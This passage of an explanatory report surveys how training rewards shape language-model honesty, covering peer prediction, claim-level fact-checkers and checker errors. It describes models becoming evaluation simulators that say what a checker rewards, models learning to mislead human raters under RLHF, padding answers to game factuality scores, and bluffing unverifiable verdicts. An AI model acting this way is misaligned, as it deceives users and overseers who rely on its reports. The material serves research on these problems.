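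They call an agent "in a position to guess correctly" if its observations always single out one answer as the most likely, and that answer is practically never wrong. They show that this condition holds exactly when the evidence settles the question for anyone with a correct model of the world. The suspicious referee meets the condition, but the referee with 99%-accurate linesmen doesn't, because his evidence is sometimes misleading.

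The suspicious referee lacks capability. Friedl and colleagues call an agent fully capable if it chooses the best policy however the environment shifts. Suppose their AI weather reporter learns that the wind gauge at its station has jammed and now always shows no wind. If a checker scores its answers against another station, a capable reporter stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements and from how windy it usually is. It can do this only if it has learned how the weather produces the measurements.

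The proof turns this observation into a bound. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the proof, had already shown that an agent that adapts nearly perfectly to such shifts must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. If the agent's expected reward is within δ of the best possible, its probabilities are off by at most kδ, for some constant k. A correct model would give the true answer a probability of 1, because the evidence settles the question, so the agent gives it at least 1 − kδ. If kδ is below one half, the agent considers the true answer more likely than all the others together, so its honest answer is the true one.

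The theorem rules out the referee who repeats calls he does not believe. To do well under every possible shift, including ones in which his linesmen really had taken bribes, he would need an accurate idea of when to trust them, so he would no longer hold the false belief. But no finite test can show that an agent does well under every shift, and a model can score well on a large set of questions with a much less accurate picture of the world than the theorem requires.

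### What fails when a condition is missing

The theorem and the reward argument depend on several conditions, and it helps to see what happens without each of them.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Suppose a navigation assistant has no notion of a bridge being open, and tracks only how long each route will take. It might learn to answer "open" whenever it expects a short delay, and earn full reward as long as closures always cause long delays. One night the police close the bridge when hardly anyone is driving, and the assistant says it is open. The assistant has no belief about whether the bridge is open, so it cannot be reporting one. Friedl and colleagues leave this problem to future work, and ask what honesty would mean for a question that matches nothing in the agent's model of the world.

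The answer also must not change the outcome. Suppose an assistant predicts whether a petrol station will run out of fuel by the evening. If it says no, there is a 10% chance of a shortage. If it says yes, drivers will rush to fill up, and the chance rises to 95%. The expected reward is therefore 0.90 for saying no and 0.95 for saying yes. Saying yes is sincere, because the assistant expects the rush, but the reward encourages it to cause a shortage. A related problem is that people may act on an answer in a way that prevents anyone from checking it. If the assistant warns that a bridge will collapse and the council closes it for repairs, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. Chen and Kash's *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* studies how to reward experts whose forecasts are used to choose between alternatives.

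If the evidence does not settle the question, an honest policy can give false answers, as it can for the referee with fallible linesmen. This does less damage than the other failures, because the referee still earns the most by being honest and the developer only has to accept some honest mistakes.

The best answer also has to vary with the state of the world. In a league where attackers were never offside, a referee could earn full pay by allowing every goal, without ever learning what his linesmen's flags mean, so we could infer nothing about his beliefs from his perfect score.

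Finally, the argument needs a reliable checker. Suppose the referee knows that the review camera stands at an angle that makes attackers on the far wing look offside when they are level with the last defender. On one play he is 90% sure that the attacker is onside, but he thinks there is an 80% chance that the review verdict will be offside. Calling offside then has an expected reward of 0.8, and calling onside has one of 0.2. His expected reward depends on his credence about the verdict, which matches his credence about the play only if the review is reliable. Friedl and colleagues prove that when a checker makes predictable errors like these in training, every fully capable agent ends up dishonest.

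### From the best strategy to a trained model

Even if every condition holds, the argument only describes what a speaker should say if it is trying to get the reward. Training may instead produce a model with some other aim, or with no aim that is easy to name.

Friedl and colleagues explain the difference by comparing training with mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which people with given preferences do best by revealing private information. In a Vickrey auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding less than the object is worth to you risks losing it and can't lower the price you pay if you win, so the best bid is your real valuation. The auctioneer has to hand over the object each time, whereas a developer wants a model to answer honestly in ordinary use, when nobody checks the answer or rewards it. The reward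 therefore has to shape what the model aims for, rather than just give it a reason to be honest each time.

Suppose three referees have made the right call in every reviewed match. One wants to say what he believes, one wants the review panel to agree with him, and one copies the linesmen's flags without thinking about offside. They all earned the same pay, so pay alone didn't favor the sincere one. But their calls would differ in a match without a review, or if the panel changed its standards. Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect feedback in training cannot by itself guarantee an AI that says what it believes, if its evaluators would err in some situation that training left out.

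Training may also stop before the model learns the best strategy. A model that learned to give whatever answer an encyclopedia would probably contain might be right on 95% of the training questions. Consulting its own beliefs might raise this to 97%, but the improvement may be too small or too rare for training to reinforce.

Despite this gap, rewarding true answers removes one cause of dishonesty. If the checker is right and the model's beliefs are accurate, training never rewards the model for saying something it disbelieves. A reward based on sales, or on how much users like an answer, can do so. Whether the model's answers then come from its beliefs depends on how training generalises, which we can't work out from the rewards alone.

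### Eliciting honest answers without knowing the truth

The rules described so far require somebody to find out the true answer. Economists and psychologists have also designed payment rules for cases where nobody can. These rules compare people's answers with one another, aiming to encourage honesty without first establishing the truth.

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. Answers score well if they are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of respondents say they have driven after drinking, but the average prediction was 20%. "Yes" then scores well, even though most people said "no". The method assumes that people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Someone who has driven after drinking will probably think it more common than the rest of the group does, and should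 therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicted. Prelec shows that truthful answers maximise a respondent's expected score even if the respondent believes they are in a minority.

Weaver and Prelec (2016) tested the method on people, mainly with questionnaires that asked which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so the researchers could catch false claims, and the scoring heavily penalised people who made them. *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (2019) describes a variant that pays respondents partly for a second task, such as a forecast, and partly for how well others who gave the same answer did on that task.

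Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied a related method, peer prediction, to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without any help and then after seeing another model's answer. The model whose answer served as the hint earns

log P(other answer, given the hint) − log P(other answer).

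If the hint raises the expert's probability for the other answer from 10% to 30%, its author earns log 3 (about 1.1). If the hint lowers the probability to 5%, its author loses about 0.7. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right. Intuitively, honest and informative answers help predict one another because they reflect the same world, whereas a lone lie doesn't help predict the other answers.

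Qiu and colleagues build on an earlier theorem that honesty is an equilibrium under this reward, meaning that no model gains by lying if all the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. The theorem assumes that all the models and experts assign the same probabilities to combinations of answers. Since real models differ, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately the best strategy if the groups of models and experts are large and varied enough.

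They also tried the method in training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of which had instructions to deceive. The only expert had 135 million weights, about a sixtieth as many as each copy, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the result. This training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than a more common method, having a model judge each answer's quality directly, even when that judge had 7 billion weights.

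In separate tests, such judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times the expert's size.

This is encouraging for cases where nobody can check the facts, but it was a fairly easy test. The deceptive copy was outnumbered three to one, and it was following an instruction rather than trying to raise its score. The researchers also scored the answers before training began, so the model couldn't try out new ways of exploiting the expert. Their theorems cover only models that deceive on their own, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion between models for further research.

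Peer prediction can also reward a mistake that the models share, because each wrong answer helps to predict the others, whereas a truth reward penalises an honest mistake however many models make it. Models trained on much the same text are likely to share many misconceptions, and a developer who wanted to correct those would still need somebody to check the facts.

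## What can external fact-checking supply, and what does it cost?

In training, a program usually does the checking, because a model writes many thousands of answers and people could not check them all. This is easy when an answer is a few words long and the right answer is already known. An answer of several paragraphs is much harder to check, since it can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false.

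### Grading a short answer

To grade short answers, a developer collects questions with reference answers. The model answers each question, and a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference to set the reward. For example, if the question is when the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed, the reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) would be 1 for "1879", which matches the reference, 0 for "1897", 0.1 for "I don't know", and −0.2 for a reply that the program couldn't read. The small reward for admitting ignorance discourages wild guesses, but a model that is more than 10% sure of an answer still has a higher expected reward if it gives that answer.

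This method suits mathematics and programming especially well because a program can compare a final number with the solution, or run the model's code on test cases and check the output.

Answers in ordinary words are harder to compare, because two people can phrase the same answer differently. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose heart disease from hospital records. Their program rewarded a diagnosis if its meaning was close enough to one in the patient's file. A language model that reviewed these decisions agreed with 98% of the rewards, but the program had rewarded only 58% of the diagnoses that the reviewer considered right.

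### Splitting a long text into claims

No single reference answer exists for a request like "Tell me about this person". Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, dealt with this by checking biographies one claim at a time. Their automatic version works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short sentences that each contain one piece of information.
2. For each of these claims, a program retrieves relevant passages from a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
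3. A language model reads the passages and judges whether they support the claim.
4. The program divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

Suppose a model makes five claims about a fictional chemist: "Elsa Lindqvist was a chemist, born in Uppsala in 1921. She invented a waterproof glue and gave most of her fortune to charity."

| Claim | What the encyclopedia has | Verdict |
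|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist was a chemist | the same | supported |
| She was born in Uppsala | the same | supported |
| She was born in 1921 | 1912 | not supported |
| She invented a waterproof glue | a paragraph about the glue | supported |
| She gave most of her fortune to charity | nothing | not supported |

The biography therefore scores 3/5, or 60%. The claim about charity may well be true, but it counts against the model just as the wrong year does. Min and colleagues ask whether a source supports a claim instead of whether the claim is true, because sources sometimes conflict and the right one to use depends on what readers trust. They examined 30 claims marked unsupported from PerplexityAI, an assistant that searches the web. Seven contradicted no single sentence in Wikipedia, and often failed because the page didn't mention something it should have mentioned if it were true. In four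 others, either Wikipedia or the human checkers had made a mistake.

An automatic fact-checker gets most of its accuracy from the passages it retrieves. When people checked biographies written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, they found support for 42.5% of the claims. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1% when it judged the claims from memory and 47.6% when it could read Wikipedia passages. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, which made automatic checking attractive even before anyone wanted to use it for training.

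The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human score for each model. They were less reliable on single claims, and their scores were close partly because mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. That is acceptable for comparing models, but training rewards individual answers, so a checker that is right only on average will reward some wrong answers.

SAFE, a checker from 2024, follows much the same steps but searches Google, which lets it check topics that an encyclopedia doesn't cover. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for made-up statements, describes SAFE's main parts as the language model GPT-3.5 and a Google Search service. The choice of source matters, though perhaps less than expected. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money and compared the results with SAFE's. The two versions' counts had a correlation of 0.93 for supported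 claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

Checking claims separately can also miss errors in how they are combined. If another Elsa Lindqvist was a champion skier, a biography could give the chemist the skier's medals and still get a perfect score, because each claim is true of one of the two women. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a variant of FActScore that first groups the claims by the person they fit and then checks each group.

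### Saying less, or saying safer things

A model can raise its score without learning anything new about Elsa Lindqvist by leaving out the claims it is unsure of or surrounding them with safe ones. The SAFE paper combines two measures to discourage short answers. Precision is the share of claims that the source supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number that a reader would want, capped at 100%. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. With K set to 10, four versions of the biography compare as follows.

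| Version | Supported claims | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original | 3 of 5 | 60% | 40% |
| without the two unsupported claims | 3 of 3 | 100% | 46% |
| "Elsa Lindqvist was a chemist" | 1 of 1 | 100% | 18% |
| the original plus ten true facts about glue | 13 of 15 | 87% | 93% |

The second and third versions tie for the highest precision, although the third is almost useless. F1@10 correctly puts the third version last, but it puts the fourth first by a wide margin, even though the fourth repeats both unsupported claims and adds a digression about glue. *HalluLens* reports SAFE results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

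Evans and colleagues had warned in 2021 that dividing falsehoods by total claims rewards a system for padding its output with obviously true ones. They also noticed that averages can let many small inaccuracies outweigh a clear lie. One of their remedies is to give each claim an accuracy between 0 and 1 and penalise it by (1 − accuracy)ᵃ. Developers who care more about severe falsehoods would use a higher a. Two claims with an accuracy of 0.5 are as bad as one outright falsehood when a is 1, but it takes eight such claims when a is 3.

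Counting the claims in a text doesn't show whether it includes the important ones. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that tells how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen.

At the extreme, a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer with a common misconception. They judged answers by literal truth, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though it is true according to astrology. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes even when the model in some sense knows the answer. They allowed this partly because nobody could systematically establish what a model knew.

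A model could get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering, so Lin and colleagues separately scored informativeness, or whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. For a person with internet access, the figures were 94% and 87%. When they asked GPT-3 models of different sizes what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest replied, "You smash a mirror," and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

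### Training on the scores

Researchers first trained models on factuality scores using fixed sets of comparisons. A model writes several answers to each question, a checker scores them, and the model learns to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. Tian and colleagues did this in 2023, and Tamo and colleagues report that this method worked better than rewards based on human labels.

In reinforcement learning, the checker instead scores new answers throughout training, so the model keeps getting feedback on what it currently writes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta compared the two approaches in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. Before training, VeriScore, another checker that splits texts into claims and searches Google, found support for an average of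 45.0% of the model's claims, or 23.5 claims per answer.

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the most precise of its own ten answers to each question. This raised precision to 55.9% but lowered the number of supported claims per answer to 17.5. They then trained the model on pairs of answers of similar length, because accurate answers tend to be shorter and the model might otherwise just learn to be brief. Precision rose to 67.8% and the number of supported claims recovered to 25.7. However, when a language model judged how well the answers followed the request, it chose the trained model's answers over the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

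Reinforcement learning after the same fine-tuning did better on all three measures. Precision was 68.1%, with 29.0 supported claims per answer, and its answers were preferred over the original model's 54.4% of the time. This training needed a much faster checker than the standard version of VeriScore, which took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut that to under five seconds by running many steps at once, but their checker occupied 32 high-end graphics processors, as many as the training itself.

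For an answer with F supported claims out of T, the reward was

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ B.

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. The third is meant to reward relevance and general quality; in it, B is 1 if the original model judges the new answer better than its own, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance, respectively. Chen and colleagues trained models with different combinations of these weights.

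| What the reward included | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| all three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| all three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best factual scores gave the answers that the judge rated lowest. It had raised both precision and detail by adding correct but not very relevant general statements. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

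In Chen and colleagues' table, the model rewarded for precision alone made 30.0 supported claims per answer, more than before training, although they also warn that this reward makes answers shorter. The formula may be part of the reason. It divides by T + 1, so a single correct claim scores only 1/2, while twenty correct claims out of twenty score 20/21. The one-sentence biography of Elsa Lindqvist would score 1/2, the same as the original with its two unsupported claims.

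These are large gains for a small model, but VeriScore still found no support for almost a third of the model's claims. Chen and colleagues considered human checking too expensive and did none. Their checker used different language models in training and in the final test but followed the same procedure, so the trained model may partly have learned what that procedure accepts.

Preparing the evidence in advance takes fewer resources. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that compiles a checklist of facts for each question before training. The method also adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. The drawback is that a model may say something true that isn't on the checklist.

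*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes checking a model's reasoning as well as its answer. This means using a language model to judge whether the evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning, then adding the average score to the reward for a correct answer. The model being trained gets more detailed feedback this way than from a single mark for the final answer.

Tamo and colleagues also reward reasoning that agrees with the evidence. A small language model compares the reasoning with each part of a patient's record and each retrieved document, and keeps the strongest support or contradiction it finds. A response earns 1 point for a readable format, up to 1 for correctness, and up to 2 for agreement with the evidence. On 1,000 heart cases that the models had not trained on, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy score for its top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. The share of its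 diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%.

On 173 questions from the American bar exam, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error. But the share of its correct answers with well-supported reasoning rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. The training seems to have changed how the model justified its answers much more than how often it was right.

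Rewarding agreement with the evidence can favor wrong answers over correct ones. On a bar exam question, a wrong answer whose reasoning fully agrees with the evidence earns 3 points, while a correct answer whose reasoning contradicts it earns 2. In Tamo and colleagues' medical tests, Llama-3.2-3B scored slightly lower with the reward for evidence (54.5) than without it (57.5). The method also relies on the evidence being correct, so a mistake in a patient's record can produce a well-supported wrong diagnosis.

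When Tamo and colleagues used a different model to check the evidence, the gains were much smaller. The share of correct, well-supported diagnoses rose by 1 to 16 percentage points across five models, compared with almost 30 points for Llama-3.2-3B when measured with the original checker. Tamo and colleagues suggest this is because the second checker lacked medical training. Another possibility is that the models had partly learned to satisfy the original checker.

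### What these checks cover

Fact-checking works best on settled public facts, and on mathematics and code that a program can test. Min and colleagues chose biographies because nobody can reasonably dispute whether Wikipedia supports a claim about someone's birthplace, and because Wikipedia seldom contradicts itself about one. People can still disagree about settled facts. Lin and colleagues asked two outside researchers to check samples of the TruthfulQA questions, and the researchers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, though some of these disagreements were probably hasty mistakes.

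Evaluators can't check a forecast against the outcome until the event happens. A developer can wait for the outcome or train only on questions about the past. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also judge some forecasts against their own estimates. If an assistant gives a 90% chance of snow in Rome on a particular day next July, evaluators can tell from the city's past weather that the forecast is bad.

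A private fact may be settled but unavailable to the checker. If a user asks whether an email from their landlord ends their lease, the answer depends on the lease, which a search engine can't find. A checker that treats missing evidence as lack of support would penalise a correct answer, just as it penalised the claim about Elsa Lindqvist's fortune.

Some statements also mean different things to different people. Evans and colleagues discuss the sentence "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true of height but not of volume. They propose weighting each reading by how likely listeners are to adopt it. If 80% of listeners think of height and 20% think of volume, the sentence gets an accuracy of 0.8. A program that splits a text into explicit claims usually misses what a sentence only implies.

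Fact-checking falls short most seriously when the model understands a topic better than its checker. The checker must then either penalise claims it can't verify, which keeps users from benefiting from the model's knowledge, or accept them, which lets the model lie without penalty. In 2021 Evans and colleagues did not think this was an immediate problem, because human experts with enough time could still outperform AI on almost any question. They expected AI to overtake experts topic by topic, and suggested that evaluators would then need help from AI systems they already trusted.

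### Judging overconfidence on unsettled questions

Experts can also disagree about a public question without any of them making an obvious mistake. *Truthful AI* gives the example of how minimum wage laws affect employment. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators who can't settle such a question should judge how confident a statement is, not which side it takes. Evaluators would then reject the flat claim that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but an assistant could still say that such laws don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, if it added that many people read the evidence differently.

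Evans and colleagues want cautious statements to encourage listeners to consult other sources. Giving a probability isn't enough to make a statement unconfident in this sense. An assistant that claims to have considered all the evidence and found that God is exactly 72% likely to exist discourages people from looking further.

Under the proposal, a truthful assistant could still say a lot. It could report every survey of economists on the minimum wage and summarise the main arguments, all of which a checker can verify. It could also say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that nearly all scientists disagree. Evans and colleagues want to allow this because the accepted view is sometimes wrong, and people can correct it only if someone is allowed to question it.

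One risk is that AI systems would add caveats to everything they say. Evans and colleagues expect this to irritate users, which would give developers a reason to avoid it. Cautious wording might also fail to protect people from a very skilled deceiver, so Evans and colleagues consider requiring a system to state the consensus view whenever it disagrees with that view.

If the proposal were used for training and cautiously worded claims on either side of the minimum wage debate passed, the reward also wouldn't favor the side with better evidence. An assistant might learn to sound suitably unsure while choosing whichever side its users like. Someone also has to decide which questions are unsettled, and that is often part of the dispute.

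### Who decides what is true

A developer who trains on factuality scores has to choose a source, and the model learns to agree with it. The choice hardly matters for a chemist's birthplace, but it can matter a great deal for political questions. A public body that set the standard for every AI system would have far more influence than one developer. Jones and Bergen point out that people have changed their minds about whether many claims are true, and that people around the world still disagree about others. They regard any working standard of truth as provisional, often socially constructed, and probably influenced by the biases of the researchers who use it.

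Evans and colleagues compare the worst outcome to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and describe how it could happen gradually. A government appoints sympathetic judges to the body that rules on AI falsehoods, and the judges make some politically convenient rulings. Later judges treat those rulings as precedents, or rely on AI systems that the same body has certified as truthful. The original bias could then survive long after the people responsible have left.

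As safeguards, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators should base their rulings on evidence instead of precedent, and revisit them even if nobody complains. They also suggest that AI systems should be free to state almost any view with suitable caveats, including a warning that the official evaluators would probably call it false. They are less sure how many evaluators there should be. Having several separate bodies would make it harder for one group to control what counts as true, but would also increase the chance that somebody captures at least one of them. Another possibility is a decentralised system with many contributors, like Wikipedia or a prediction market.

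The United States has made a version of truthfulness a condition for selling AI to the government. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires developers not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo on how agencies should apply the principles.

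The order's section on uncertainty is close to what Evans and colleagues proposed for unsettled questions. But the order doesn't create an independent body to judge whether a model's answers are true, so the agencies decide, and their leaders answer to the president. It also names only one side's views as a dogma. A company that wants government contracts therefore has a reason to train its models towards what current officials will accept, and a later government could keep the requirement and name a different dogma.

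## What does a model learn when the checker is wrong or cannot check?

All checkers make mistakes. Reference answers contain typos, search-based programs misread their sources, and human raters run out of time or share a popular misconception. How much harm a mistake does in training depends largely on whether the model can predict it. A checker can also be accurate about everything it checks but unable to confirm one kind of answer, so the developer has to reward that answer without verifying it.

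### Random errors and learnable errors

Suppose a model must answer A or B and is 90% sure of A. A fault in the checker reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. Answering A earns 1 if A is right and the verdict stands, or if A is wrong and the fault reverses the verdict, so its expected reward is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Answering B has an expected reward of 0.26. With a perfect checker, the expected reward would be 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The fault shrinks the difference, so training may need more examples to detect it, but A still has the higher expected reward. More generally, if the fault reverses a fraction e of the verdicts, an answer in which the model has credence c has an expected reward of e + (1 − 2e)c. This rises with c as long as e is below one half, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it believes is most likely correct.

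Suppose the question is whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It isn't, but 70% of the raters think it is, and one rater picked at random judges each answer. A model's average reward is then 0.7 for repeating the misconception and 0.3 for telling the truth. These rewards don't depend on the model's credence, so even a model that is 99.9% sure the wall isn't visible would earn more by saying it is.

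Adding raters helps with random errors but makes shared ones worse. If five raters are each independently wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. If five of the raters in the Great Wall example vote, the majority is wrong 84% of the time.

A low error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a checker rewards the truth on every question. If a checker reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, the truth is still the best answer to every question. But if it is wrong about only 1% of questions, always about the same popular myths, it rewards falsehoods on that 1%.

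Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, on some training question, the agent's best guess about the checker's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. A misconception shared by only 30% of raters would not count, because the truth would still earn 0.7 on average. In their formal model, the checker always gives its best guess from what it can observe, but it can still err predictably, for example because the agent has evidence that the checker lacks.

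A model can also learn some errors that look random. Suppose a typing error in the reference answer dates the collapse of the Tay Bridge to 1897 instead of 1879. No general pattern would let the model predict this error, but it can memorise the wrong date if training repeats the question often enough.

### Evaluation simulators

Friedl and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.1) that if the checker makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent is dishonest. The agent becomes an evaluation simulator, which says what the checker would judge true instead of what the agent believes. This term extends the "human simulator" that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021 to include checkers that aren't human.

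The idea of the proof is simple:

1. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches the checker's and 0 otherwise. Its best answer is therefore the one it thinks the checker is most likely to give.
2. If there is a learnable mistake, then on at least one question in training this answer differs from the one that the evidence best supports.
3. A fully capable agent always gives the answer with the highest expected reward, so on that question it gives the checker's answer.
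4. A fully capable agent also has an accurate model of the world, by the earlier result of Richens and Everitt, so it believes the answer that the evidence supports. It is saying something it does not believe.

The proof of step 4 cites a theorem that also requires the agent's evidence to settle the question, a condition that Theorem 5.1 does not list. This gap looks harmless, because an agent with an exactly accurate model will have the best guess that the evidence supports, even if the evidence leaves room for doubt.

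"Dishonest" is also a weaker claim here than it sounds, because their definition requires an honest agent to be honest in every answer. A single learnable mistake by the raters is enough to rule out an honest agent. If the raters were wrong only about the Great Wall, an evaluation simulator would tell the truth about everything else.

The larger assumption is that the model is fully capable, meaning that it chooses the best policy under every possible shift in its environment, which no real model does. A real model might never learn which myths its raters believe, and might keep answering from its own beliefs, earning slightly less reward. It might also come to believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, in which case repeating the myth would be an honest mistake.

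The theorem still shows which way training pushes. Greater capability brings a model's honest answers closer to the true ones when the checker is reliable, but if the checker makes mistakes that the model can learn, greater capability makes it better at finding the questions on which a false answer is rewarded.

### Persuading raters who are short of time

People who have only a few minutes to judge an answer rely on shortcuts, which a model might learn to exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using two tasks with known right answers. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The models had about 7 billion weights,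 which was small even in 2024.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments. The other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated their raters, who mostly wrote a few simple tests, by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

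People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each argument, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

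| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

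After training, raters approved more answers, although the answers were hardly more often correct. The reading models invented evidence both before and after training, but afterward they did it more convincingly and no longer contradicted themselves halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. One such program passed every test that its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

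When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that faults in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, had made wrong answers persuasive.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The experiments they did not correct might hold up, but the figures in the table are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a sound training run.

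Even if the figures are right, they do not show that the models were lying. A model can learn to argue well for whatever answer it picks, and its wrong answers may be honest mistakes. Other researchers had trained a model to sabotage its code, and a kind of probe detected its faulty programs almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on their own model, where it did little better than guessing. The deception may have been harder to detect, or the model may have had no belief in the right answer for the probe to find.

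### Paying for an answer that no test can confirm

A checker can reward falsehoods without making a mistake about what it checks. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) considers a model that must say whether a Python function is correct or buggy. If the model says "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input for which the function returns the wrong result. Running the function can confirm this. But no test can confirm "correct", because a function that passes a thousand tests may fail the next one. The checker therefore rewards "correct" without confirmation.

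In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's examples, a function should return a given term of an arithmetic sequence, but for the fifth term of 1, 3, 5, ... it returns 7 instead of 9. A model that says "buggy" earns r if it gives an input that exposes the bug, such as this one, and nothing if its counterexample fails. A model that says "correct" earns b for certain. They call saying "correct" here a bluff.

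Let p be the share of the model's attempted counterexamples that work. On a buggy program, an attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b, so true verdicts should survive training if

pr / b > 1.

If both verdicts get the same reward, a model that succeeds in 70% of its attempts gets 70% of the reward it could get by bluffing. Even a model that is very good at finding bugs would get more reward if it stopped reporting them.

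The training algorithm samples eight answers to each question and strengthens those that earn more than the group's average. One coding model in the study, with 3 billion weights, started with p = 0.735, and a bluff earned b = 0.3. If r is 0.388, an attempt earns 0.285 on average, and pr/b is 0.95. The average reward in a group of two bluffs and six attempts is then about 0.289, so training strengthens the bluffs and weakens the attempts. If r is 0.51, an attempt earns 0.375 on average and pr/b is 1.25, so training on this program strengthens the attempts.

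The rule is related to a result by Rad and colleagues about noisy checkers, which Bottman and Oblomkov discuss. In that model, training makes the model worse exactly when the checker accepts false answers more often than true ones. Rewarding "correct" without checking amounts to accepting a false answer every time.

### Testing the rule

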